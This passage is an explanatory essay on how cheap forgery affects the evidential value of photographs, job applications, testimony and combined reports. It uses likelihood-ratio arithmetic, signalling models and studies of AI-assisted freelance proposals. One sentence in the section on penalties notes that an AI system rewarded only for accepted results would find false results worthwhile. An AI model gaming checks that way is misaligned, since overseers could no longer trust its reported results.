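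Convincing deepfakes make genuine recordings weaker evidence too, much as harmless king snakes that look like coral snakes make the coral snake's colours a less reliable warning. People can lose knowledge this way even if no fake ever fools them, because a careful viewer who withholds judgement learns nothing from a genuine recording.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022) accepts that deepfakes cause this loss but denies that it seriously threatens the value of video. In its illustration of Fallis's worry, a video of a politician committing a crime has a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes exist and perhaps a 50% chance afterwards. Even this fall need not make the video useless. If the accusation had a prior probability of 10%, the ratio fell from 81 to 9, and the video still raised the accusation's probability to 50%. The ratio would have fallen to 1 only if the prior had already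 been 50%.

The paper's main objection is that photographs can remain reliable despite fakes, as snakes' warning stripes can despite mimics, if something keeps most signals honest. It lists four things that could do this: shared interests, physical limits on faking, the effort and expense of faking, and the punishment of cheats. It adds that trusting pictures could be worthwhile even if most were fake, provided mistakes did little harm, as with funny cat videos.

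The point about how hard fakes are to make is much weaker now. In 2022 the paper could still say that a convincing deepfake took special hardware, editing skills and considerable time. It conceded that photographs might lose their value as evidence if fakes became as easy to make as honest pictures, and the insurer now faces fakes that are almost that easy to make. However, shared interests and punishment could still keep r low.

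*Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* objects that Fallis treats all videos as a single group whose value as evidence fakes can reduce. Deepfakes of a minor actor in a Moldovan television series do no harm to a viewer in London who will never think about that actor. An educational film with a synthetic Franklin Roosevelt may also do no harm if it shows him doing things he really did.

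These examples limit Fallis's conclusion but don't affect his definition, because a likelihood ratio always concerns a particular kind of evidence for a particular claim. The insurer needs the false-report rate for claimants' photographs of car damage, which it can't get from the number of fake videos in the world.

### Fakes that no inspection can expose

In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) use the title term for deepfakes that cost nothing to make and that nobody can tell from authentic recordings by examining the content alone. They expect such fakes to arrive because developers can use each new detector to train a better generator. For example, researchers once found that they could recognize deepfakes by how the faces blinked, but generators soon produced faces that passed this test.

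They doubt that secure cameras will solve the problem. Some cameras attach a cryptographic mark showing which device made a recording, but a forger can use one to film a deepfake playing on a screen. In 2018, researchers also showed they could alter police bodycam footage on the device itself.

The prediction may be wrong. Much of the expert opinion behind it dates from 2018 and 2019, and it relies on a particular kind of generator that learns by competing against a detector. Kamitani and Shirakawa explain that, in theory, if such a generator learns to match real data perfectly, even the best possible detector has a likelihood ratio of 1. Real generators may not achieve a perfect match.

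Even if a forgery passed as often as a genuine claimant's photograph does, which is 95% of the time, a convincing photograph would still be evidence unless every false claimant forged one. The ratio would be 0.95 / (0.95 × r), or 1 / r. If one false claimant in ten forges, the ratio is 10, and a convincing photograph raises belief from 90% to 98.9%. If half forge, the ratio is 2 and belief rises to 94.7%. If all of them forge, belief stays at 90%.

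Inspecting the image more strictly would no longer help. An inspector who rejected twice as many photographs would reject genuine and forged ones at the same rate, so forgeries would make up the same share of the photographs accepted.

Diamantis and colleagues conclude that authentication would become circular. If a fake differs from a genuine recording only in showing something that never happened, anyone authenticating a recording must first prove the event it was supposed to prove. This is true if the insurer demands proof. But partial evidence from outside the image, such as a towing bill, can make it more likely that the damage is real and the photograph genuine without proving either.

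### "It could be fake, so it is worth nothing"

This inference is mistaken because the possibility that a photograph is fake means only that the false-report rate is above zero, not that the likelihood ratio is 1. The insurer's photographs could always have been fake, yet their ratio was 19 when one false claimant in 20 sent a convincing forgery. A photograph would be worthless as evidence only if false claimants produced convincing photographs as often as genuine claimants do.

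A more serious version of the argument concerns knowledge. Diamantis and colleagues compare the threat of deepfakes with Descartes's demon, an imaginary being that deceives us about everything we see. Some philosophers dismiss the demon because nothing suggests that it exists. Others say we can know something only if we could not easily have been wrong, and that a demon could be deceiving us only if the world were very different. Neither reply works for deepfakes, which exist and could easily deceive us.

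The philosopher Duncan Pritchard holds that knowledge depends on how easily we could have been wrong. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* explains why it is awkward for him to defend knowledge from video by saying that any given video is probably genuine. Lotteries are his reason for not defining the risk of error as a probability. Someone with one ticket in a million will almost certainly lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw.

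Even if these arguments show that a viewer cannot know something from a video alone, the video can still give the viewer reason to be more confident of it. The insurer might not know that a claim is genuine when its probability is 98.9%, but it has a better reason to pay than it had at 90%.

### Worthless evidence and evidence against a claim

A claims handler who decides that photographs now prove nothing is giving them a ratio of 1, and so should return to the prior of 90%. Rejecting the claim on those grounds would treat the photograph as strong evidence of fraud, with a ratio far below 1.

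This mistake is easy to miss when the prior is low. If someone posts a worthless video of a politician taking a bribe, a viewer who ignores it will still think the bribe probably never happened, which is nearly the same conclusion as disbelieving the accusation. The difference matters for an insurer whose customers are mostly honest, because an insurer who ignores worthless evidence for a claim will still think the claim is probably true.

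Mistaking real evidence for fake may already be harming honest insurance claimants. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports an investigator's concern that people in the insurance business are dismissing real recordings as synthetic.

Signs of forgery can count against a claim, but their weight also depends on their likelihood ratio. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) considers a detector that flags 90% of synthetic images and 1% of genuine ones. If only 1% of images are synthetic, about 52% of the flagged images will be genuine. By the same arithmetic, an image that the detector does not flag has only about a 0.1% chance of being synthetic, down from 1%. The absence of a flag is therefore useful evidence of authenticity, if the detector works as well on images from the latest generators.

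An honest claimant might also send a fake photograph, for example a driver who forgot to take a picture before the repair. Suppose 1% of genuine claimants and 15% of false claimants send a photograph that the insurer correctly identifies as forged. The ratio of these rates is 1/15, so belief that the claim is genuine falls from 90% to 37.5%. The forgery is strong evidence against the claim, but an insurer that rejected every such claim would turn away many people with real damage.

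The absence of a record can also count against an item. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers recordings that can carry a signed record of where they came from, which forgers cannot copy. In one of its examples, 30% of recordings are fabricated and 90% of genuine ones carry the signature. An unsigned recording that passes a strong detector has a 69% chance of being genuine, almost the same as the 70% chance before either check. Passing the detector is good evidence that the recording is genuine, but the missing signature cancels this out because only 10% of genuine recordings are unsigned.

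## Does free forgery mean that most evidence will be forged?

Even when a fake photograph costs nothing to make, a false claimant still has to weigh what it could gain against what it could lose if caught.

### When forging pays

Suppose a false claimant gains money if a forgery succeeds and pays a penalty if it fails. Forging pays when:

gain × chance of escaping > penalty × chance of being caught

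Suppose a forged claim would bring in 1 if it succeeded, and the penalty for being caught, a fine and a criminal record together, is equivalent to losing 20. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected gain is 0.95 and the expected penalty is 1.00, so the forger should expect to lose overall. At 4%, the figures are 0.96 and 0.80, so the forger should expect to gain. The expected gain and penalty are equal when the chance of being caught is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

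This small fall in detection can destroy the value of the evidence, even though forging is free at both rates. If every false claimant faces these stakes and acts on them, nobody forges when detection is 5%, and a convincing photograph is excellent evidence. At 4%, they all forge, and if the insurer catches forgers only through its checks, 96% of the forgeries pass. False claimants then send convincing photographs about as often as genuine claimants do, so the photographs are worthless as evidence.

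The change is less abrupt when people have different amounts to gain. If gains are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the share of false claimants who forge rises only from 47% to 58% when the chance of being caught falls from 5% to 4%.

Free forgery matters most where the effort of making a fake was what deterred people. If a fake cost 0.5 to make, forging would not be worthwhile at a 4% chance of being caught, but it would be if the fake were free. At a 10% chance, the expected penalty is 2.00, so forging isn't worthwhile even when it is free.

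Penalties matter as much as inspection. An insurer that only refuses suspicious claims imposes almost no penalty, so forging is worthwhile unless inspectors catch every fake. The same would hold for an AI system whose training rewarded accepted results and never penalized false ones. The insurer's behaviour also makes the extremes of no forgery and universal forgery unstable. If nobody forges, inspection seems wasteful, but cutting it may push the chance of being caught below the 4.8% needed to deter forgery.

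Forgers are not guaranteed to gain anything either. *Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* points out that a fake meant to swing an election has to reach undecided voters at the right moment, through media they use. Free software does not provide any of this. Many amateur fakes of one candidate might even make each fake less credible.

### Costly signals

Evidence can separate honest people from dishonest ones if the dishonest find it harder to produce. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) studied this in hiring. In his model, employers cannot see ability, but able people find education easier. A degree can then reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

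For example, suppose any applicant would put in up to 10 units of effort to be thought able. A page of good tailored writing takes an able applicant 1 unit and a less able applicant 2. An application slightly longer than five pages then proves ability, because a less able applicant would need more than 10 units to imitate it. The able applicant needs about 5.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a page to 0.8 for the able applicant and 1 for the less able one. Proving ability then takes ten pages, which cost the able applicant 8 in total. The signal is informative because the two costs differ, so if AI cut both to zero, no length would prove anything.

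*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models companies that sell AI writing help to job applicants. In the model, this help can leave society worse off even when employers still identify every able applicant, because the extra writing can outweigh the effort saved. Employers can also use evidence that AI helps less with, such as a supervised work trial. But a greater capacity for such trials can reduce what employers learn, because the AI company may respond by serving less able applicants instead of able ones.

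Penalties for forgery create the same kind of cost difference. A genuine claimant and a forger may both get a photograph for free, but only the forger risks punishment for sending it.

### Free messages

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody punishes lies. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and receiver have similar enough interests.

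Suppose the damage to a car is equally likely to be any amount up to $10,000. A garage reports the damage to an insurer that wants to pay exactly that amount. The garage wants $1,000 more, to do a more thorough job, and dislikes getting either more or less than that. The insurer can't trust an exact figure, because the garage would add $1,000 to it. But it can trust a report of "minor" or "major" if the dividing line is $3,000. It then pays the average for each group, which is $1,500 for minor damage and $6,500 for major damage.

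A garage with a $2,000 repair wants $3,000. That is closer to the $1,500 payment than to the $6,500 one, so the garage truthfully reports minor damage. A garage with a $3,000 repair wants $4,000, which is exactly halfway between the two payments, so the line between the two reports has to fall at a $3,000 repair.

If the garage wanted more than $2,500 above the true cost, it would call every repair major, and the insurer would learn nothing. The same problem arises with a claimant who wants as much money as possible or an applicant who wants any job available.

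### Proof that people can withhold

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and a paper by Sanford Grossman from the same year showed that when people can hide evidence but can't fake it, silence becomes suspicious.

Imagine sellers of used phones with battery scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, all equally common. Each seller has a certificate that nobody can forge, and buyers know this. If buyers assume that a phone offered without its certificate has an average score of 60, the sellers with scores of 100 and 80 will show theirs. The average among the rest is then 40, so the seller with 60 shows a certificate too. That leaves an average of 30, and the seller with 40 does the same. Buyers can conclude that a phone offered without its certificate has a score of 20.

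Free forgery reverses this, because if anyone can print a certificate for 100 without risk, every seller will show one, and buyers should expect the overall average of 60. A missing certificate also stops being a bad sign, just as a missing photograph did for the insurer. Even unforgeable certificates can mislead if sellers test each phone several times and show only the best result.

### The cost of lying

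Many real situations fall between talk with no penalty for lying and proof that nobody can fake. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) models situations in which people can say anything, but bigger lies are worse for the liar, perhaps because of guilt or the risk of punishment.

In a simplified version, exaggerating an insurance claim by $200 costs the claimant the equivalent of $100, and exaggerating by $400 costs the equivalent of $400, because the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration. The insurer pays each claim minus the exaggeration it expects. Each extra dollar claimed therefore brings in a dollar, and it costs the claimant less than a dollar until the exaggeration reaches $200. So everyone exaggerates by $200, and the insurer, expecting this, deducts $200 and pays the right amount.

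Every claim in this example is false, yet the insurer learns the true loss. If lying cost half as much, everyone would exaggerate by $400 and the insurer would deduct $400. But an honest newcomer who claims the exact loss receives too little.

This works less well near the policy limit. Claimants with large losses can't exaggerate beyond the limit, so they all claim the maximum, and the insurer can't tell their losses apart. As lying gets easier, more claimants claim the maximum.

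### Do recordings keep people honest?

Free forgery may also affect people who never forge anything. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings help to keep ordinary testimony honest. Sometimes they expose a lie, as when Richard Nixon denied involvement in the Watergate cover-up for months, then had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Rini thinks recordings matter more as a deterrent, because anyone who describes a public event knows that somebody may have filmed it and so has a reason to be truthful and careful, even if nobody did.

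She worries about public disputes in which someone dismisses a damaging recording as a deepfake and nobody can settle the matter. After several such disputes, people might trust a recording only as much as they trust whoever supplied it, as they would a painting. They could no longer use recordings to correct testimony, because a recording would just be more testimony. Speakers would then have less reason to be honest.

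The forger's condition shows how this could happen. Suppose a politician is considering a lie that has a gain of 1 and a penalty of 20 if caught. There is a 6% chance that somebody has a recording that contradicts the lie, and the public would believe such a recording 95% of the time. The chance of being caught is then 5.7%, so the expected penalty is 1.14, which is more than the gain. Even if nobody has faked anything, the public might come to believe such recordings only 70% of the time. The chance of being caught would then fall to 4.2% and the expected penalty to 0.84, so the politician would expect to gain by lying.

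One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be altered, yet they still rely on testimony. Rini replies that moving pictures grip viewers more strongly than photographs, and that a forger with a generator can quickly produce a second recording to support one that people doubt. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), she adds that people could fall back on video when Photoshop undermined photographs, but may have nothing to fall back on if video is undermined too.

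Her argument is a prediction, and she calls her claims about the consequences speculative. She suspects that people have lied less since recording became widespread, but she has no measurements of this.

Reputation and institutions also kept people honest before there were sound or film recordings. Rini dates the first known sound recording to 1857 and the oldest surviving film to 1888, long after courts began punishing perjury and dishonest traders began losing customers. Rini accepts that the fear of being known as a liar or a fool gives even people without good will a reason to be honest.

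*Deepfakes and Political Misinformation in U.S. Elections* goes further, arguing that recordings restrain only speakers who expect someone to use their words against them. In its example, Adam leaves a voicemail saying he is at work when he is in a bar. If the voicemail goes to a casual acquaintance, the recording hardly restrains him. If a security camera then films him walking drunkenly to his car and the police stop him, he has a strong reason to admit that he has been drinking, but mainly because the police can investigate and the law can punish him.

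This reply shows that detection and punishment need not depend on recordings, but police and courts now rely on recordings heavily, so replacing them may not be easy. Institutions can also be deceived. Moldoveanu and Baum (2026), in *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, warn that dishonest speakers exploit the certification and trust that normally make statements credible.

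### AI-written job applications

In hiring, a signal that was hard to produce suddenly became almost effortless. Applicants can now use AI to imitate the effort that a good cover letter used to require, though this isn't forgery.

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a proposal. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*), so any clue about a worker beyond the price is valuable.

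The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the worker had tailored them to the job. They also used click records to estimate how long workers spent reading each job post and writing a proposal. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half.

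| Measured result | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation (a common measure of how much scores vary) of extra tailoring helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. In the last four months of the study, it helped as much as cutting the bid by $14.85, so tailoring had lost about two-fifths of its value to employers.

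Much of the change occurred because tailoring no longer reliably indicated effort. Before ChatGPT, a given worker's proposals were better tailored when the worker spent longer on them. Among later proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower on tailoring. Time spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see it and could no longer reliably infer it from the proposal.

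These are comparisons of two periods, and other things changed between them. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, for example, and more of them came from newcomers. Ratings also exist only for workers who were hired.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and simulated a market in which written proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs lost the most, because they could no longer justify their prices. Workers' overall gains from the market fell by 4%, while employers were almost unaffected because lower wages made up for hiring less able workers.

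Nobody has observed these gains and losses directly. The simulation also assumes that employers give tailoring less weight than the study found they still gave it in 2024.

### Follow-up studies

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised November 2026) examined the same site's launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. The tool cost eligible subscribers nothing extra, and employers couldn't see who used it. Nearly two-thirds of eligible workers tried it, but only about 17% of all cover letters over the next five months were written with it. Some workers may have used ChatGPT instead, so the true share of AI-written letters was probably higher. Still, not everyone used the tool every time, even though it was free and carried no penalty.

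The link between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private messages from interested employers, weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Callbacks depended less on tailoring even for letters written without the tool, so workers who tailored their letters themselves also gained less from the effort. Employers gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores when choosing whom to contact, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

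Cui and colleagues found no evidence of changes in total hiring, job completion or wages, though they regard this result as preliminary. It is some reason to doubt that the losses were large, but it doesn't show whether able workers lost jobs to less able ones.

Evidence on prices is mixed. Cui and colleagues found no significant change in employers' sensitivity to price. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) found that on another site, Upwork, price became more important after ChatGPT in the work most exposed to AI, while information about workers' skills became less important. This result fits the simulation, but clients may also have cared less about skills because AI could do more of the work.

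In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested more directly how AI affects judgement. In their 2023 experiments, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. They wrote each one first without ChatGPT and then with it. Experienced evaluators, who knew which versions involved ChatGPT, judged how likely each writer was to be an expert.

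ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%, although on one measure the change was too small to detect. The evaluators were also willing to pay 6% to 9% more for costlier evidence, such as a background check. But they judged writers from non-English-speaking countries more accurately. ChatGPT made it easier for everyone in that group to write well, but it helped the experts more than the non-experts, so the difference between their applications grew.

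## Can many pieces of evidence make up for weak ones?

The evaluators who judged AI-assisted applications were willing to pay for more evidence, which is a natural response when one piece becomes weaker. Whether more evidence helps depends on where it comes from. A few people who saw an event separately can make almost anything believable. But if one forger produced every page of a thick file, the whole file may be no stronger as evidence than a single page.

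### Babbage's independent witnesses

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, answered Hume by appealing to the number of witnesses. In *On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, a chapter of a book from the 1830s, he accepted Hume's maxim that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood would be more improbable than the miracle. But he argued that testimony could meet this standard.

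He imagined witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and have no connection with one another. If two of them answer the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions, we should expect both to be right 9,801 times, only one to be wrong 198 times, and both to be wrong once. When they agree, they are right 9,801 times for every time they are wrong. Each witness has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01, or 99, and the ratio for the pair is 99 × 99, or 9,801.

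Six such witnesses would all be wrong once in a trillion times. Using Hume's principles, Babbage put the odds against a dead man's return to life at 200 billion to 1, so their all being wrong was one-fifth as likely as the miracle. By Bayes' rule, their testimony would raise the probability of the miracle to about 82%.

Even an event with odds of one in a trillion needs only one more witness. Six witnesses have a combined ratio of 99⁶, or about 941 billion, which raises belief in the event to 48%. A seventh multiplies the odds by another 99 and raises belief to 98.9%. Witnesses who were each right only six times in ten would have a ratio of 1.5 each, and 69 of them would also make the event more likely than not.

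We can multiply the ratios like this only if the witnesses are independent in the sense that Olsson (2002) defines in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* Once we know whether the event happened, one witness's report must not change what we expect another to say. Until we know, one report should make us expect others to agree, because the same event influences them all. Two people who watched a crash from opposite pavements could meet this condition, but not if one had told the other what to say.

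### The common-source ceiling

Now suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a common source would have produced all seven reports whether or not the event happened. A common source is a single person, system or process behind several pieces of evidence that look separate. One forger might have written every statement, or all the witnesses might have read the same false story. In the other 999 cases, the witnesses are independent, as Babbage assumed.

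| Reports in agreement | Combined ratio if certainly independent | Combined ratio with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a common source |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99 | 90 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 891 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 969 |
| 7 | about 93 trillion | 932 |

Seven reports now raise the probability of the event from one in a trillion to only about one in a billion. Nearly all of that increase comes from the first two reports. The ratio even falls slightly after the third, because honest witnesses sometimes make mistakes and seven are less likely to agree than three.

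The combined ratio can never exceed 1,000 in this example. To see why, let c be the probability that, if the claim is false, a common source would produce all the reports. This is one way in which the reports could appear without the event, so the false-report rate for the whole set is at least c. The probability of the reports if the claim is true is at most 1. Therefore:

combined likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / c

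If the ceiling is 1,000, no number of reports can make a claim more likely than not when its prior odds are below 1 to 1,000. This is Millican's revision of Hume's maxim, applied to all the reports together. A believer and a sceptic who agree on c also agree on the ceiling, though they may end up with very different beliefs.

The ceiling exists only if the source can produce reports when the claim is false, and can supply the hundredth report as easily as the first. The second condition seldom held when a forger had to imitate seven people's handwriting, because each additional letter was another chance to fail, so c shrank as the letters accumulated. When forgery takes no effort, extra letters may hardly reduce c. The value of c can also change if we learn more about the source, for example that the witnesses live in different countries and have never been in contact.

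This result applies when a claimant sends the insurer a photograph, a repair estimate, a towing bill and a neighbour's statement. If each item had a ratio of 19 and they were independent, their combined ratio would be about 130,000. But if one in 20 false claimants would use a generator to forge the whole file, and all of it would pass inspection, the file's ratio is at most 20, barely more than the original photograph's ratio of 19.

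A fifth document from the claimant wouldn't help much. The insurer would do better to get the towing record directly from the towing company. If only one in 100 of these forgers could also arrange a false entry there, c would fall from 1/20 to 1/2,000, and the ceiling would rise to 2,000.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

A faulty procedure can act as a common source even if every witness is honest. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) examined police identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick a criminal out of a line of people. They took their error rates from an earlier experiment, in which witnesses picked the right person 52% of the time. When the criminal was absent, 80% of witnesses still picked somebody, so with six people in the line, a witness would choose an innocent suspect about 13% of the time.

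The suspect might also stand out, perhaps because nobody else in the line-up matches the description. Gunn and colleagues assumed that each witness to such a biased line-up would choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. With a prior of 50%, their model gives these probabilities of guilt when every witness picks the suspect.

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | No parades biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
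|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 97.7% | 58.5% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If one identity parade in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three, because fair parades seldom produce unanimity. Thirteen witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect in about one in 5,000 fair parades, but they would all pick the suspect in a quarter of biased ones. If all thirteen agree and one parade in 100 is biased, there is about a 96% chance that theirs was, and a biased parade provides no evidence about guilt. If only one in 10,000 is biased, that chance is still about 20%.

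Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. The reason given in the Talmud is that judges must wait a day in the hope of finding something in the defendant's favour, but the rule also makes statistical sense. If we use modern estimates of jury accuracy and suppose that one trial in 100 is biased, the chance of guilt is only about 59% after a unanimous vote to convict, but more than 99.9% after a vote of 18 to 5. These figures are rough, since judges talk to one another and nobody knows how often trials were biased.

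The results also depend on bias being all or nothing. If witnesses at a biased parade still picked guilty suspects slightly more often than innocent ones, confidence would fall at first and then rise again as more witnesses agreed. And a forger who knows that unanimity looks suspicious can add a few doubts and discrepancies.

Agreement can stop being useful even when it isn't suspicious. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a computer test for prime numbers. Each round wrongly passes a non-prime at most one time in four, so 64 rounds should let one through less than once in 10³⁸ times. But a memory error can change the program so that it passes every number. They estimate that the chance of this on an ordinary computer that has been running for a month is much higher, at about 2.6 in ten trillion.

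That is already greater than the chance of a non-prime surviving 21 rounds, so further rounds add little. Passing more rounds doesn't lower confidence, because a real prime also passes every round, but it can't raise confidence above the limit set by the faulty machine. Error-correcting memory helps far more than running the test again.

### Henry's tall tales

A common source can also produce reports about many different events. The philosopher Robert Fogelin imagined a man named Henry who says he has met Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat next to Desmond Tutu on a plane and been stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. We might believe any one of these stories, but as they multiply we stop believing Henry at all. Fogelin thought we stop because the stories are so unlikely to all be true, and that the same reasoning lets us dismiss reports of miracles.

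McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* gives a different explanation. Suppose each meeting has a prior probability of 1%, and so does Henry being an extravagant liar. If a meeting happened or Henry is such a liar, the probability that he tells the story of that meeting is 80%. Otherwise, it is zero.

| Stories told | Probability that the first story is true | Probability that Henry is a liar |
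|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 99% |
| 3 | just over 1% | 99.99% |

Henry's first story, about meeting Woody Allen, makes it much more likely both that the meeting happened and that he is a liar, because either would explain a story we didn't expect to hear. If he is honest, he must have had a second lucky meeting to tell the second story, whereas a habit of lying would explain both. So when Henry says he also met Desmond Tutu, it becomes less likely that he met Woody Allen. By the third story, his word has almost no effect on what we believe about any of the meetings.

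McGrew compares this to winning lotteries. Winning one lottery with a million tickets is as improbable as winning three with 100 tickets each, so Fogelin's appeal to improbability can't explain why the three wins are more suspicious. They are more suspicious because a single cheat could have arranged them all, while an honest winner would have to get lucky three times.

A single report of a miracle doesn't have this structure, so McGrew concludes that Henry's case gives no general reason to dismiss such reports. Their false-report rate could still be high for other reasons.

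### When does agreement support the truth?

Reports can also support one another without repeating the same claim. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry in which one source says the killer wore a butler's jacket, another says the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third says the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, a property philosophers call coherence.

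The coherence of the reports doesn't help if the sources made up the story together. It also doesn't help if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest, because the detective then has one observation presented as three. Bovens and Hartmann therefore require each source to observe the fact it reports without relying on the others. The sources must also be partly reliable, meaning that they are more likely to report something if it is true, but are sometimes wrong.

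Their formula shows how coherence can help when these conditions hold. Suppose three sources each report a different fact, and each is twice as likely to report its fact if the fact is true as if it is false. The prior probability that all three facts are true is 5%. If the story is so tightly connected that the facts are either all true or all false, the three reports raise that probability to about 30%.

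A looser story with the same 5% prior might have a 30% chance that exactly one fact is false, a 45% chance that two are, and a 20% chance that all three are. The same reports then raise the probability that all three facts are true to only about 15%, because the loose story can be partly false if just one source is mistaken, whereas the tight story can be false only if all three are.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether worthless reports can become credible by matching each other. C. I. Lewis thought each report needed some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour replied that if independent witnesses agree closely enough, the only plausible explanation is that their reports are true, even if none was credible alone.

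Olsson proved Lewis right, given the usual definitions. A report that is worthless alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of ones still gives 1. BonJour's view seems plausible because we rarely know that a witness is worthless. If there is some chance that she is reliable, her report has a ratio above 1, and agreement with other reports can strengthen the evidence further.

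The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes attempts to rescue BonJour's position. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of the proof, later proposed other definitions of independence and of having no credibility. He showed that agreement can help under these definitions, but not that it must.

More coherent reports aren't always more credible, even when the sources are honest. Olsson compares two groups reporting a die roll. In a group of two, both people say it landed on one. In a group of 100, 99 people say it landed on one and the other says "one or two". The pair agree perfectly, but we should trust the larger group more. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that no ranking of stories by coherence can guarantee that the more coherent story is more credible, even with everything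 else equal.

Strange details can make agreement more convincing. *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, and Laplace's example of drawing a numbered ticket from an urn shows how it works. If two independent witnesses, each truthful nine times in ten, name the same ticket out of ten, the odds that they are right are 729 to 1. If they name the same ticket out of 1,000, the odds rise to about 81,000 to 1, even though that ticket was less likely to be drawn, because two liars are less likely to pick the same wrong number by chance. But having more tickets doesn't make their agreement more convincing if one person told them both which number to say.

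### True evidence chosen to mislead

A person can mislead others as badly with genuine evidence as with forgeries. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever salesman selling a closed box that may contain a diamond. By law he can say only true things, but he needn't say everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The buyer has to consider that the salesman would have kept quiet about any signs that the box was empty.

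*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* works this out for a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. The listener starts out thinking that heads and tails are equally likely to be the favoured side. Somebody tosses the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads.

If the reporter had decided in advance to report those three tosses, each head would double the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. But if the reporter always mentions every head and no tails, the other seven tosses must have been tails. The odds are then 2³ / 2⁷, or 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. So the same three true statements can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the reporter chose them.

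Selecting evidence can be very misleading when there is plenty to choose from. In *Deception by cherry picking*, a coin that lands heads only a third of the time is tossed 2,000 times, and someone picks out 100 of the tosses, 70 of them heads, to show a listener. The tosses are real, but a listener who took them for a random sample would calculate a ratio of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, in favour of the false conclusion that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time.

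Requiring the 100 tosses to be consecutive would leave less room for trickery, because there would be only 1,901 places to start. Choosing the best one could make a particular misleading run appear at most 1,901 times as often. Dividing a trillion by 1,901 still leaves more than 500 million, so a dishonest person is very unlikely to find 70 heads in such a run if the coin favours tails.

### Why am I being shown this?

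A careful listener has to consider how likely someone was to show her this item, as well as how likely its content is to be true. A well-known game-show puzzle illustrates the difference. A prize is behind one of three doors, and you choose door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is and always opens an empty door that you didn't choose, opens door 3.

The host would always open door 3 if the prize were behind door 2, but only half the time if it were behind door 1, assuming he chooses at random when both other doors are empty. Being shown door 3 therefore favours door 2 by a ratio of 2 to 1, so switching is the better choice. If you considered only the content of this evidence, that door 3 is empty, doors 1 and 2 would seem equally likely.

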